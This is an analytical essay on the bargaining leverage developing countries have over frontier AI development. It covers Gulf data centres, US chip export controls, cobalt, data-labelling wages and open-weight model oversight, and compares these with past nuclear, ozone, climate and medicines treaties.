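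The Emirati state has to build most of this generating capacity. The full campus would raise the country's electricity consumption by about a quarter. One project, due in 2027, will cost $6.1 billion and combine 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to deliver one gigawatt day and night. A new gas-fired plant will supply another gigawatt specifically for data centres.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. The United States and the UAE lead its ranking of host countries, but with a one-year delay the United States would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

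This gives a rough limit on what a host can demand before construction. If the UAE can open a site a year sooner than the next country, a developer should accept conditions that cost it up to about 5% of the site's value. Regular inspections would cost far less than that. A power to halt training runs might cost far more, and the developer could build in Finland or Canada instead. The limit falls if a competing country speeds up. In Carnegie's ranking, India would move from fifth place to second by cutting a year from its timelines.

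A host government has more bargaining power once a data centre is built, because the owners cannot move the power lines and cooling systems elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW at the Abu Dhabi site will cost about $7.6 billion. The government could then threaten to cut off the electricity, but doing so would reduce its income from the site and deter other investors. The UAE in particular is counting on AI to help replace its oil income.

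The war with Iran showed how the sudden loss of data centres in a host country affects those who depend on them. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla told EnterpriseAM that a company of that size can move its services to another country relatively easily, unlike a state that runs its own servers (*A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its*, 2026). AWS said in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. Customers who relied on that single zone therefore suffered most, while frontier training continued in the United States.

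The attacks have also made the UAE a more expensive host. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials are revising the plans for the campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The sources also said officials are considering air defences and underground halls. Each site would need its own grid connection and backup power. Large training runs, the work that matters most to catastrophic risk, work best when the chips are close together, so dispersal may make the campus less useful for them.

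### Chips on American terms

A country that hosts data centres needs chips as well as power, and the UAE buys its chips from abroad. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

In July 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) obtained better terms when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that administers export controls, allowed the Emirati government and a list of approved companies to buy advanced chips without a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, justifies this by citing military partnership, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and cooperation against the diversion of American technology. An American export control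 officer works with local authorities in the UAE.

G42 and its affiliate Core42 must apply to BIS to keep their approved status if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. The rule does not explain what becoming an American company involves. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Saudi Arabia has weaker access because it depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

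In November, BIS tightened the rules for several other host countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company can, which pushes these countries towards foreign operators.

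The same rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 750 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. If a data centre in Johor takes on a large Chinese customer next year, its operator will need American permission for the new use, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

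The Vanguard USA adds that the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting if a country tolerates evasion. American officials want these countries to close a gap in the chip controls, and are threatening penalties instead of offering incentives.

Host countries cannot easily get chips from China either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

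Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, is more optimistic about the Gulf's position. He told EnterpriseAM that American cloud companies and the Gulf are now locked in to each other, and that the region will gain autonomy as it becomes part of America's computing network. He may turn out to be right. If OpenAI came to run a fifth of its work in Abu Dhabi, for example, Washington could not cut off the site without hurting a leading American company. But the capacity about to open in the UAE is only 0.4% of world compute, and the UAE still depends on the United States far more than the reverse.

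Gulf states also supply money, which could in principle give them influence over safety. The Emirati fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. But no Gulf investor holds 5% of Anthropic, the stake that would require disclosure in the company's October share-offering documents. A shareholder that small can ask questions at a meeting but cannot delay a release, and Anthropic has many other willing investors.

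### Inspection, and the forecast that training would move

A host government still controls the land, the building permits and the grid connection. It can require operators to report how many chips they have and how much power they use, and it can send inspectors. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such figures could help inspectors notice a site big enough for frontier training.

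They would not reveal what the chips are computing. To find out, the inspector needs the operator's records or access to its software, which a foreign company may refuse to provide. Host governments would see even less under a "digital embassy", where a state keeps its servers in another country under its own laws and the host agrees not to look inside. The UAE has explored such arrangements, and Estonia has had one in Luxembourg since 2019. If AI developers obtained similar terms, the host could no longer check whether they were complying with a safety rule.

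In 2023, Abungu and colleagues proposed two kinds of regulation for countries like India. To use a state supercomputer, a developer would have to report large training runs and pause them if the model showed dangerous capabilities and signs of misalignment. Private owners of supercomputers would have to report large runs and perhaps verify their customers' identities.

The US government has since imposed a version of these customer checks. Under the November rule, if a data centre will not give its chip supplier enough information about who owns its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The checks are designed to detect Chinese ownership, so a customer from California could train a dangerous model without triggering a warning. But a host government could ask for a copy of the paperwork that now exists and add questions about safety.

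The 2023 paper also forecast that developers might train frontier models in the South. Its reasons were that land is cheap, incentives are generous, some countries have good fibre connections, and training, unlike answering users' queries, does not require a data centre close to the users.

Three years later, the forecast has come partly true. A leading developer is due to use a large site in the UAE, which was not one of the paper's main examples. By 2028 that site could be as powerful as New Carlisle is now, and its design does not rule out frontier training. But Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect Emirati agencies and businesses to advanced models, which means running models more than creating them. The largest sites under construction are still in the United States, as are the five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list.

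The paper's assumption that countries like India would keep access to the most powerful chips has held up less well. Singapore, the paper's other main example, is among the five countries on the November list, but India is not. Any Southern state that wants to set conditions for training now has to consider whether the US government will approve the chips it needs to host that training.

### Cobalt from the mine to the chip

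Cobalt looks like a better source of leverage, because the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's supply. Most of the country's cobalt is a by-product of copper mining in the provinces of Lualaba and Haut-Katanga. Plants near the mines turn the ore into cobalt hydroxide, a crude powder, and lorries take weeks to carry it to ports such as Durban. Most of it then goes by ship to China.

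Chinese companies refine the large majority of the world's cobalt and own many of the big Congolese mines. They turn most of the cobalt into battery chemicals. Specialist suppliers purify a tiny part much further and sell it to chip factories, which use it to line the copper wires in some advanced chips. The lining keeps the copper in place and helps the wires last longer.

Chips need very little cobalt. A film three nanometres thick on a standard silicon wafer, 30 centimetres across, weighs about 2 milligrams. If a chip needs ten such films, a wafer uses 20 milligrams, and one tonne of cobalt is enough for 50 million wafers, more than TSMC produces in a year. Actual use is higher because factories waste much of the material, but even a hundred times as much would be a trivial share of world output.

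Data centres may also use cobalt in their backup batteries, but many operators can choose lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain none. If the Congo stopped exporting cobalt, makers of electric cars and phones would run short long before makers of AI chips. A small stockpile could supply a chip factory for years, and chipmakers could easily outbid other buyers for the remaining cobalt.

The Congolese government suspended cobalt exports in February 2025, when prices were very low, and replaced the ban with quotas that October. Its annual quota for 2026 and 2027, 96,600 tonnes, is less than half of what the country produced in 2024. The cobalt price more than doubled during 2025. A poor state can therefore raise the world price of a mineral by withholding it, and can survive doing so for months.

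The Congolese government wanted a better price, and the buyers it hurt were mostly Chinese refiners and battery makers. The policy also had a drawback, because high prices encourage car makers to switch to cobalt-free batteries and help Indonesia compete as the second-largest producer, which gets cobalt from its nickel mines. The shortage would barely have affected OpenAI if Kinshasa had used it to demand that the company delay a model.

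China controls refining, which matters more than mining. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth elements, which it also refines, and the United States made trade concessions to restore the supply. The Congo cannot do the same with cobalt until it can refine the metal itself, which would take capital, reliable electricity and years of construction.

American chip export rules add to this imbalance. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (Katten, 2026) lists the Congo as a restricted country because it is under an American arms embargo. The operator of a data centre anywhere in the world may need a licence to get new chips if it wants to rent a Congolese company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide.

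AI uses far more copper than cobalt, for wiring, electrical transformers and cooling. Chile is the largest producer, but it mines only about a quarter of the world's copper, and data centres are a small part of demand. If Chile banned copper exports, it would lose its main export and hurt builders and power companies everywhere, while AI companies would be among the buyers best able to pay the higher price.

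### Labelling pay and the cost of a model

Data labelling depends on people's work, so a government could make it more expensive by changing labour law. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers choose between a model's answers, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers people like. They then train the original model further, using the preference model to score its answers.

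The preference model limits how much labour a developer needs because, once trained, it can score millions of answers without further human judgment. Abungu and colleagues note that OpenAI used 40 labellers for one important study of the method.

They propose making training more expensive by raising labellers' wages and taxing the contractors, but they acknowledge that few governments would tax an industry that employs their own citizens. They suggest that donors could overcome this by attaching conditions to aid and loans, which would mean rich countries putting pressure on labelling companies through poor ones.

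Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model, including chips, electricity and researchers, and hires 1,000 labellers in Nairobi for 250 days at $15 a day, near the reported rate. The labellers' pay comes to $3.75 million. If Kenya doubled it, the model's total cost would rise by 0.75%. If a contractor charges the developer four times what it pays the labellers, and still does so after the raise, the developer's labelling bill would rise from $15 million to $30 million, and the total cost would rise by 3%.

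Without the markup, Kenya would have to raise pay from $15 to about $215 a day to increase the cost of the model by 10%. The developer would hire people in another country well before then. But if a small company spent $5 million in total and hired 200 labellers on the same terms, doubling their pay would cost it $750,000, or 15%. So the proposal would mostly burden small developers, while the companies that build frontier models could pay the difference without changing their plans.

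Doubling pay would help the workers a great deal, which is reason enough for a government to consider it. But it would do little to slow the development of dangerous AI unless labelling were a much larger share of the budget than in this example.

Developers have also replaced some human labelling with AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic used this feedback to make its model less harmful, and kept human feedback for making it more helpful. According to the 2023 paper, future methods were likely to combine people and AI in this way, so human labellers would still play a major role.

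The larger change since then has been training on tasks that software can check. A computer can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a program the model has written to see if it works, so no labeller has to compare two answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on this method for R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025.

Developers still need human labellers, because software cannot easily check whether legal advice is sound or a reply is kind. But they increasingly want doctors, lawyers and programmers who can write hard problems and explain how to grade them. The 2023 paper cited a suggestion by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the more sophisticated labelling was already going to richer countries. India has many people trained for this work, but workers whose main qualification is their willingness to read disturbing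 text for $15 a day have less bargaining power than they did in 2023.

Companies on both sides of the data-labelling trade have ended work in Kenya. Sama, the contractor that supplied OpenAI with Kenyan labellers, ended that work in February 2022, months ahead of schedule, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya. The workers lost their income within days, and there was no sign that any developer missed a deadline.

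Data labellers striking together across Kenya, India, the Philippines and several other countries would be harder to replace, at least for a few months. To organise such a strike, workers who rarely meet and often use different platforms would have to trust that nobody elsewhere would take their jobs. No government has tried to coordinate one.

Abungu and colleagues also observe that the success of human feedback lets companies present their models as safe enough and argue against limits on development. Making feedback scarce could weaken that argument. But a labour ministry could improve safety more directly by setting conditions on the quality of the work, such as enough time to judge each answer.

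### Open-weight models and the people who modify them

Southern countries are mostly recipients of open-weight models. American and Chinese companies publish the parameters, and developers in Nairobi or Bengaluru download them. Southern governments therefore have no supply to withhold, but they could offer to control what people in their territory do with the models.

The value of that control depends on how good the models are. Epoch AI judged in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. On a specific dangerous skill such as hacking, open models could be further behind or not behind at all. Still, if the gap is only months, an alarming capability in a closed model could become available to everyone before most parliaments have finished a first debate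 on it.

Modifying a model also takes much less computing power than training one. Low-rank adaptation, a common technique, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A later version compresses the model to fit on less hardware, and its inventors used it in 2023 to adapt a model with 65 billion parameters on a single chip in about a day. Adapting the largest open models now takes more hardware than that, but still far less than the 750 H100s at which the November export rule starts to apply to customers from embargoed countries.

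The November rule deleted a US control on exporting the parameters of advanced closed models. The control dated from January 2025, and Washington had never enforced it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It did not cover open models, so companies could already publish those. Without it, foreign regulators can rely a little less on American law to keep dangerous parameters in the United States.

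A regulator in New Delhi could require anyone who releases a modified model to register it, test whether the changes have weakened its safeguards, keep records of the training data, and report serious incidents. For the most capable models, it could require approval before release. India briefly tried something similar in March 2024, when its technology ministry told online platforms to get government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement within two weeks.

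Kenya's data protection commissioner could act sooner if a developer had trained a model on personal data without a lawful basis. The commissioner can investigate, order changes and fine a company up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of its turnover, whichever is lower. India's data protection law allows much larger fines, up to 2.5 billion rupees. But because both laws protect personal data, a developer who used only public manuals to teach a model to find weaknesses in power-grid software might not break either.

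Enforcement would work best against a company with an office, customers and a bank account. For example, a Nairobi start-up that sells a modified model to hospitals has a lot to lose from a fine, and the hospitals can ask to see its test results before they pay. Such companies are also the least likely to remove a model's safeguards, because their customers want a reliable product.

An individual who wants a dangerous model is much harder to reach. She can download the parameters, rent a few chips from a provider in another country and post the result under a false name. The regulator in Nairobi may never learn that she lives there. If it does, it can prosecute her, but other people will already have copies of the model. It can also ask the website hosting the file to remove it, but the website is probably foreign and may not comply.

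The number of developers makes supervision even harder. According to figures cited in the 2023 paper, Indian developers contributed about 24% of AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, which was more than the United States or the EU and Britain combined. No ministry could review all these projects before release. It would have to limit its rules to a small class of projects, such as changes to models above a certain capability, and rely on cloud companies to report customers who use enough computing power to make such changes.

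Those reports would miss anyone who runs a model on their own hardware, and the original developer would still make the most important decision, which is whether to publish the model's parameters. If DeepSeek or Meta withholds the parameters of a dangerous model, the Indian government has no copies to police. Once the parameters are published, even an excellent regulator could catch only some of the people who misuse the model.

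## What developing countries won in earlier treaties: nuclear weapons, ozone, climate and medicines

Southern governments supply little that AI developers could not replace, but they can offer the signatures, votes and compliance that a treaty needs. Abungu and colleagues base their claim about multilateral rules on earlier agreements, but most of their evidence concerns the wording of those agreements. Evidence about wording does not establish whether it changed anyone's conduct or whether developing countries obtained it.

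### The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons but must pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them. The treaty's original term was 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

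The vote gave developing countries leverage, because the Western states and Russia wanted the treaty to be permanent. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted to renew it for 25 years at a time, so that the nuclear powers would have to make progress on disarmament to keep it. In 1994 the movement also asked for a target date for eliminating nuclear weapons, a ban on nuclear tests by 1995, and a ban on bomb material that would cover existing stocks as well as new production.

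South Africa had unusual standing in this dispute because it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Its diplomats favoured extending the treaty for renewable periods, but Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled them on 1 April 1995, about two weeks before the conference, because he thought the treaty too important to risk. He wanted South Africa to support extending it permanently, alongside a set of principles on disarmament, which two officials drafted overnight. One of them, Jean du Preez, describes these events in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

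South Africa's delegates then went to New York and kept the Non-Aligned Movement from agreeing on a 25-year renewal. *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) adds that Benin helped, after France persuaded it to. So the movement arrived at the conference without a common position on the main question.

The parties made the treaty permanent on 11 May without a vote. According to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020), they also agreed to hold more thorough reviews every five years and adopted the principles, which included a test ban treaty by 1996, talks on a ban on bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. They passed a resolution, important to the Arab states, supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

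Historians disagree about whether the nuclear powers needed to offer any of this. Extending the treaty permanently required the support of 90 of its 178 parties. Onderco and Van Wyk found a German count from shortly before the conference that listed 101 countries as firmly committed to permanent extension and 12 as leaning towards it. They conclude that the extension would have passed without the principles. Du Preez is less sure. Canada claimed 103 signatures for permanent extension, but many of the delegates who signed told him privately that they had no instructions from home. Two advocacy groups that studied the delegations' speeches found only 63 to 73 countries in favour of unconditional permanent extension, with about 92 undecided or supporting something else.

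Even if the majority was safe, a vote could have split the treaty's members. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), written four months later, estimates that as many as a third of the parties would have refused to accept indefinite extension without the accompanying decisions. The developing countries probably could not have stopped the treaty from becoming permanent, but they could have made the extension look forced on the weak by the strong, and the nuclear powers made concessions to avoid that.

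The concessions shrank during drafting. Mexico wanted the nuclear powers to stop testing until a test ban took effect, but France and China reduced this to a promise of "utmost restraint". The text called the elimination of nuclear weapons an "ultimate goal", which a government could read as either the most important goal or the last one to be reached. China tested a weapon four days after the decision, France announced in June that it would conduct up to eight tests, and China tested another weapon in August, according to the report's summary by the Acronym Institute (1995).

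The test ban treaty arrived on time. India, which had never joined the NPT, blocked it in the negotiating body in Geneva, where any participant could stop a decision. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. Still, none of the five nuclear powers has conducted a confirmed nuclear test since July 1996, although the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020. The deadline that developing countries won may have contributed to this halt in testing, but the United States already supported a ban, and France said it was testing so that it could sign one.

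Progress on reducing arsenals is harder to credit to the 1995 package. In 2000 a group that included Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa won 13 practical steps and an "unequivocal undertaking" from the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. A further list of actions followed in 2010. The three review conferences since then, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, all ended without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the five nuclear powers disagreed about nearly everything else at the latest conference but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Most of the other states managed to keep language supporting the test ban treaty.

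Du Preez accepts that making the treaty permanent eroded the leverage that came with a renewal date. He also doubts that the parties could have agreed to renew it in 2022, when one of the conferences failed. The threat to let the treaty lapse was always awkward for the countries making it, because the treaty also protects them from neighbours who might otherwise build a bomb. For these reasons, Mbeki's decision makes sense.

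The histories support a weaker claim than that of Abungu and colleagues, who write that the Non-Aligned Movement's efforts at review conferences "significantly democratized" the treaty. In 1995 the movement divided, and a new member that broke with most of the others supplied the draft. The review process became stronger, but the five nuclear powers kept their privileged position and no longer faced a deadline that might have put pressure on them.

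### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Frustration with the NPT led 122 states, most of them developing countries, to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another country to station them on their territory. They must also help victims of nuclear use and testing and clean up contaminated land under their control, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

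The supporters had a large majority and their opponents had no veto in the negotiation, so they were able to write the treaty they wanted. But nobody could make the nuclear-armed states join, and none has. No NATO member has joined either. When the first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, with South Africa presiding, the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to ABC Color's *Guterres alerta de aumento de riesgo nuclear* (2026).

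Supporters expect the treaty to work indirectly, by making nuclear weapons less respectable. That would make it harder for banks to finance their manufacturers and for allied governments to host them, and eventually harder for their owners to keep them. Treaties on other weapons give this some support. The United States never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines but used hardly any for decades afterwards. Such norms can also weaken, and five European countries have recently left the landmine treaty out of fear of Russia. Some pension funds and banks now refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons hope for a similar effect.

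There are also small signs that the movement has influenced the NPT. The news agency IPS reports that the final draft at the 2026 conference referred for the first time to the humanitarian and environmental effects of nuclear testing, the main concern of the ban's supporters. But delegations seldom mentioned the ban treaty there and never adopted the draft.

All nine nuclear-armed states, however, were modernising their weapons in 2025, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual assessment by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The total has fallen for decades because Russia and the United States have dismantled retired warheads faster than countries have deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects that to reverse. China is expanding its arsenal faster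 than any other country, and France's president ordered an increase in March 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

The ban treaty can't fairly be blamed for these decisions, and five years is a short time for a norm to spread. But there is no sign so far that it has led any nuclear-armed state to give up a warhead. The comparison with landmines is weaker than it looks, because armies can replace landmines with other weapons fairly easily, while governments that have nuclear weapons regard them as the basis of their security. Washington and Beijing seem to see frontier AI as more like nuclear weapons than landmines.

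### Why India and China could hold out for an ozone fund

Developing countries had much more to bargain with over the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying it. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years.

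India and China did not sign. They said that rich countries had released nearly all the CFCs and were now asking poor ones to give up a cheap technology just as their people were beginning to buy refrigerators. A few Western companies controlled the substitutes and would profit from the switch. The two governments wanted access to the replacement technology and money to cover the extra cost.

India and China used only a few percent of the world's CFCs, but their use was growing, and both could make the chemicals themselves. They had about 2 billion people between them in 1990. If their consumption had reached even the 0.3 kilograms per person that the protocol allowed developing countries, which was less than Americans used, they would have used 600,000 tonnes a year. That is more than the roughly 550,000 tonnes that a 50% cut everywhere else would have saved, since the whole world used about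 1.1 million tonnes in 1986.

Developing countries didn't have to threaten anyone to make this point, because the growth would have come from ordinary economic development. That growth would have harmed their own citizens too, but governments that had already decided to pay to protect the ozone layer worried more about its ruin. People with pale skin, who are more likely to get skin cancer from ultraviolet light, also live mostly in richer countries.

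The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, which would lose access to CFCs from member countries and eventually to markets for products containing them. China hoped to export refrigerators, so it had a good reason to join if the terms improved. The United States at first opposed a new fund, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but gave way after allies and some of its own chemical companies pressed it.

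In London in June 1990, the parties created a fund with $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. Developing countries got half the seats on its governing committee, and neither they nor the developed countries could be outvoted. The parties also wrote into the protocol that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

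This time both sides changed their conduct. Rich countries have paid for projects worth more than $4 billion through the fund, and developing countries had largely stopped producing CFCs by 2010. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

A later violation showed how much the treaty depended on measurement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air, which made it easier to pay for compliance, whereas an AI training run leaves no comparable trace in another country.

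The bargain was also cheap, because companies were developing workable substitutes for most uses of CFCs and a few hundred million dollars could pay for whole industries to switch. India and China would have had much less success if the fund had needed to pay for replacing coal power, as became clear in the climate talks soon afterwards.

### Climate: different duties and a number the islands wanted

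The UN climate convention of 1992 includes the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All countries must help to limit climate change, but how much each must do depends on its wealth and its contribution to the problem. As with ozone, developing countries had some leverage because their future emissions could overwhelm any cuts that rich countries made.

Developing countries first won an exemption from binding emissions targets, which the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set only for industrial countries. The United States Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound industrial countries but exempted developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol. By the time of the Paris conference in 2015, China was the largest emitter, and the leading powers would not accept another agreement that divided rich and poor countries so sharply.

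India had become the third-largest emitter and relied on coal to bring electricity to its people. Narendra Modi argued in Paris that rich countries should make the deepest cuts because of their past emissions and because they had the most room to cut. India wanted every part of the agreement to distinguish between developed and developing countries.

Abungu and colleagues see the Paris Agreement as a success for India and its supporters. The agreement repeats the principle of differentiated responsibilities. It calls on developed countries to lead with absolute emission cuts across their economies and only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets. Abungu and colleagues have "no doubt" that India's forceful stance, backed by other developing countries, made a big difference.

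The negotiating history is less flattering than this account, though India's support certainly mattered a great deal to the hosts. The agreement qualifies the principle with the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances", which closely follows wording that the United States and China had agreed in 2014. The phrase allows for differences between countries without dividing them permanently into two groups. The United States also succeeded in having the agreement say that developed countries "should", rather than "shall", take the lead. The near-final text said "shall", which the Obama administration feared would create a legal duty that needed the Senate's approval. The French hosts changed the word in the last hours as a technical correction.

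India lost ground compared with Kyoto, because every country now has to submit a climate plan, but it kept the freedom to decide what its plan would contain. That mattered to a government determined to go on using coal. At the Glasgow conference in 2021, India, with China's support, used its leverage to weaken a rule, pressing the other parties at the last minute to replace a call to "phase out" coal power with one to "phase down" its use.

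India has built solar and wind power faster than it promised in 2015, though falling prices account for much of that. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were at a record high in 2025, ten years after the Paris conference.

Small island states had no such leverage, since they produce less than 1% of the world's emissions. For years governments had discussed limiting warming to 2 degrees Celsius above pre-industrial levels. The Alliance of Small Island States, formed in 1990, argued that this could leave some of its members uninhabitable, and asked for 1.5 degrees. At the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, Tuvalu and a few other countries stopped the conference from adopting a deal built around 2 degrees. The next year, governments agreed to review whether to lower the limit.

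The review gave the islands scientific support. In Paris, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, Tony de Brum, assembled a coalition that came to include the European Union, the United States and Brazil. Governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 degrees and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5. In return, the islands made a concession on compensation. At American insistence, the conference stated that the agreement's article on loss and damage from climate change provides no basis for liability.

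The 1.5-degree goal these countries won had practical effects. The Paris conference asked the UN's climate science panel to study it, and the panel reported in 2018 that meeting the goal would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. Many governments, including Britain and the EU, then adopted that date. So a group of countries with almost no power over emissions helped change the policies of some large emitters, although they needed an official scientific panel and several willing governments to do it. The world will probably miss the goal. Average warming over the single year 2024 exceeded 1.5 degrees, and in 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century.

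In 2019, a group of Pacific law students proposed asking the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, what international law requires states to do about climate change. The government of Vanuatu, another island state, took up the idea and gathered more than 130 co-sponsors for a General Assembly resolution putting the question to the court. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in March 2023.

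In a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that states have a general duty under customary international law to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate. It rejected the argument of several large emitters that the climate treaties contained all of a state's duties on the issue. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement still has this general duty. The court also said that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate private companies under its jurisdiction, and that countries harmed by a breach may be entitled to compensation if they can prove that the breach caused the harm.

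The opinion is not binding, and the United States still left the Paris Agreement six months later. But courts and campaigners in other countries can rely on it, and Vanuatu didn't need any large power's permission to obtain it. The duty to prevent harm across borders is older than climate law and could, in principle, apply to a government that lets an AI company release a dangerous system. A court would find it harder to decide what proper care means for AI than for climate, because climate scientists can say roughly how far emissions need to fall, while experts don't agree on which AI precautions are enough.

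### Medicines, and a procedure that hardly anyone used

The dispute about medicines began with TRIPS, an intellectual property agreement that required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents on inventions, including drugs, for at least 20 years. Poorer members had extra time to comply. Meanwhile HIV was killing millions of people in Africa, and patented treatment cost more than $10,000 a year per patient.

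Developing countries had an alternative to the patented drugs. India did not yet have to grant patents on medicines themselves, and in February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination treatment to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. Brazil was also making its own HIV drugs. TRIPS already allowed governments to issue compulsory licences, which let another company make a patented product without the owner's consent. But governments that considered this feared lawsuits and American trade sanctions. Thirty-nine drug companies had sued South Africa over a law that would make cheaper medicines available, and dropped the case in April 2001 after a public outcry.

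That spring, the WTO's African members asked for a special discussion of patents and access to medicines. The discussion took place in June, and the African members set out their case in a joint paper with 17 other developing countries, including Brazil and India. They wanted confirmation that nothing in TRIPS would prevent governments from protecting public health.

They also had leverage in trade negotiations. The United States and the European Union badly wanted to start a new round of trade talks in Doha in November 2001, after a meeting in Seattle had failed to start one in 1999. The WTO decides by consensus, so they could not do it without African support. That autumn, after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, the American health secretary threatened to override the German company Bayer's patent on an antibiotic. This made it hard for the United States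 to argue that African countries should not override patents in an emergency.

In the Doha Declaration, WTO members agreed that TRIPS should not prevent them from protecting public health, and that each government could decide for itself when to issue a compulsory licence. The declaration mostly confirmed a right that governments already had, although Abungu and colleagues treat it as permitting such licences. Confirming the right was still valuable because it made the right safer to use.

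They also credit South Africa with leading the campaign. South Africa's court case drew worldwide attention, but Zimbabwe often spoke for the African Group in Geneva, and Indian manufacturers, Brazil and health charities were just as important. President Mbeki, who had steered his country's nuclear policy in 1995, publicly questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government delayed HIV treatment for most public hospital patients until 2004.

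The Doha Declaration postponed a solution for countries without drug factories. Compulsory licences didn't help them, because under TRIPS these licences were mainly for supplying the country that issued them. The United States blocked a solution in December 2002 because it wanted to restrict the diseases covered. On 30 August 2003, WTO members agreed that a country could import generic drugs made under a compulsory licence elsewhere. The importer had to notify the WTO of the drug and the exact quantity it needed, and the exporter had to make the pills or their packaging look different. Governments also had to take steps to prevent resale in richer markets.

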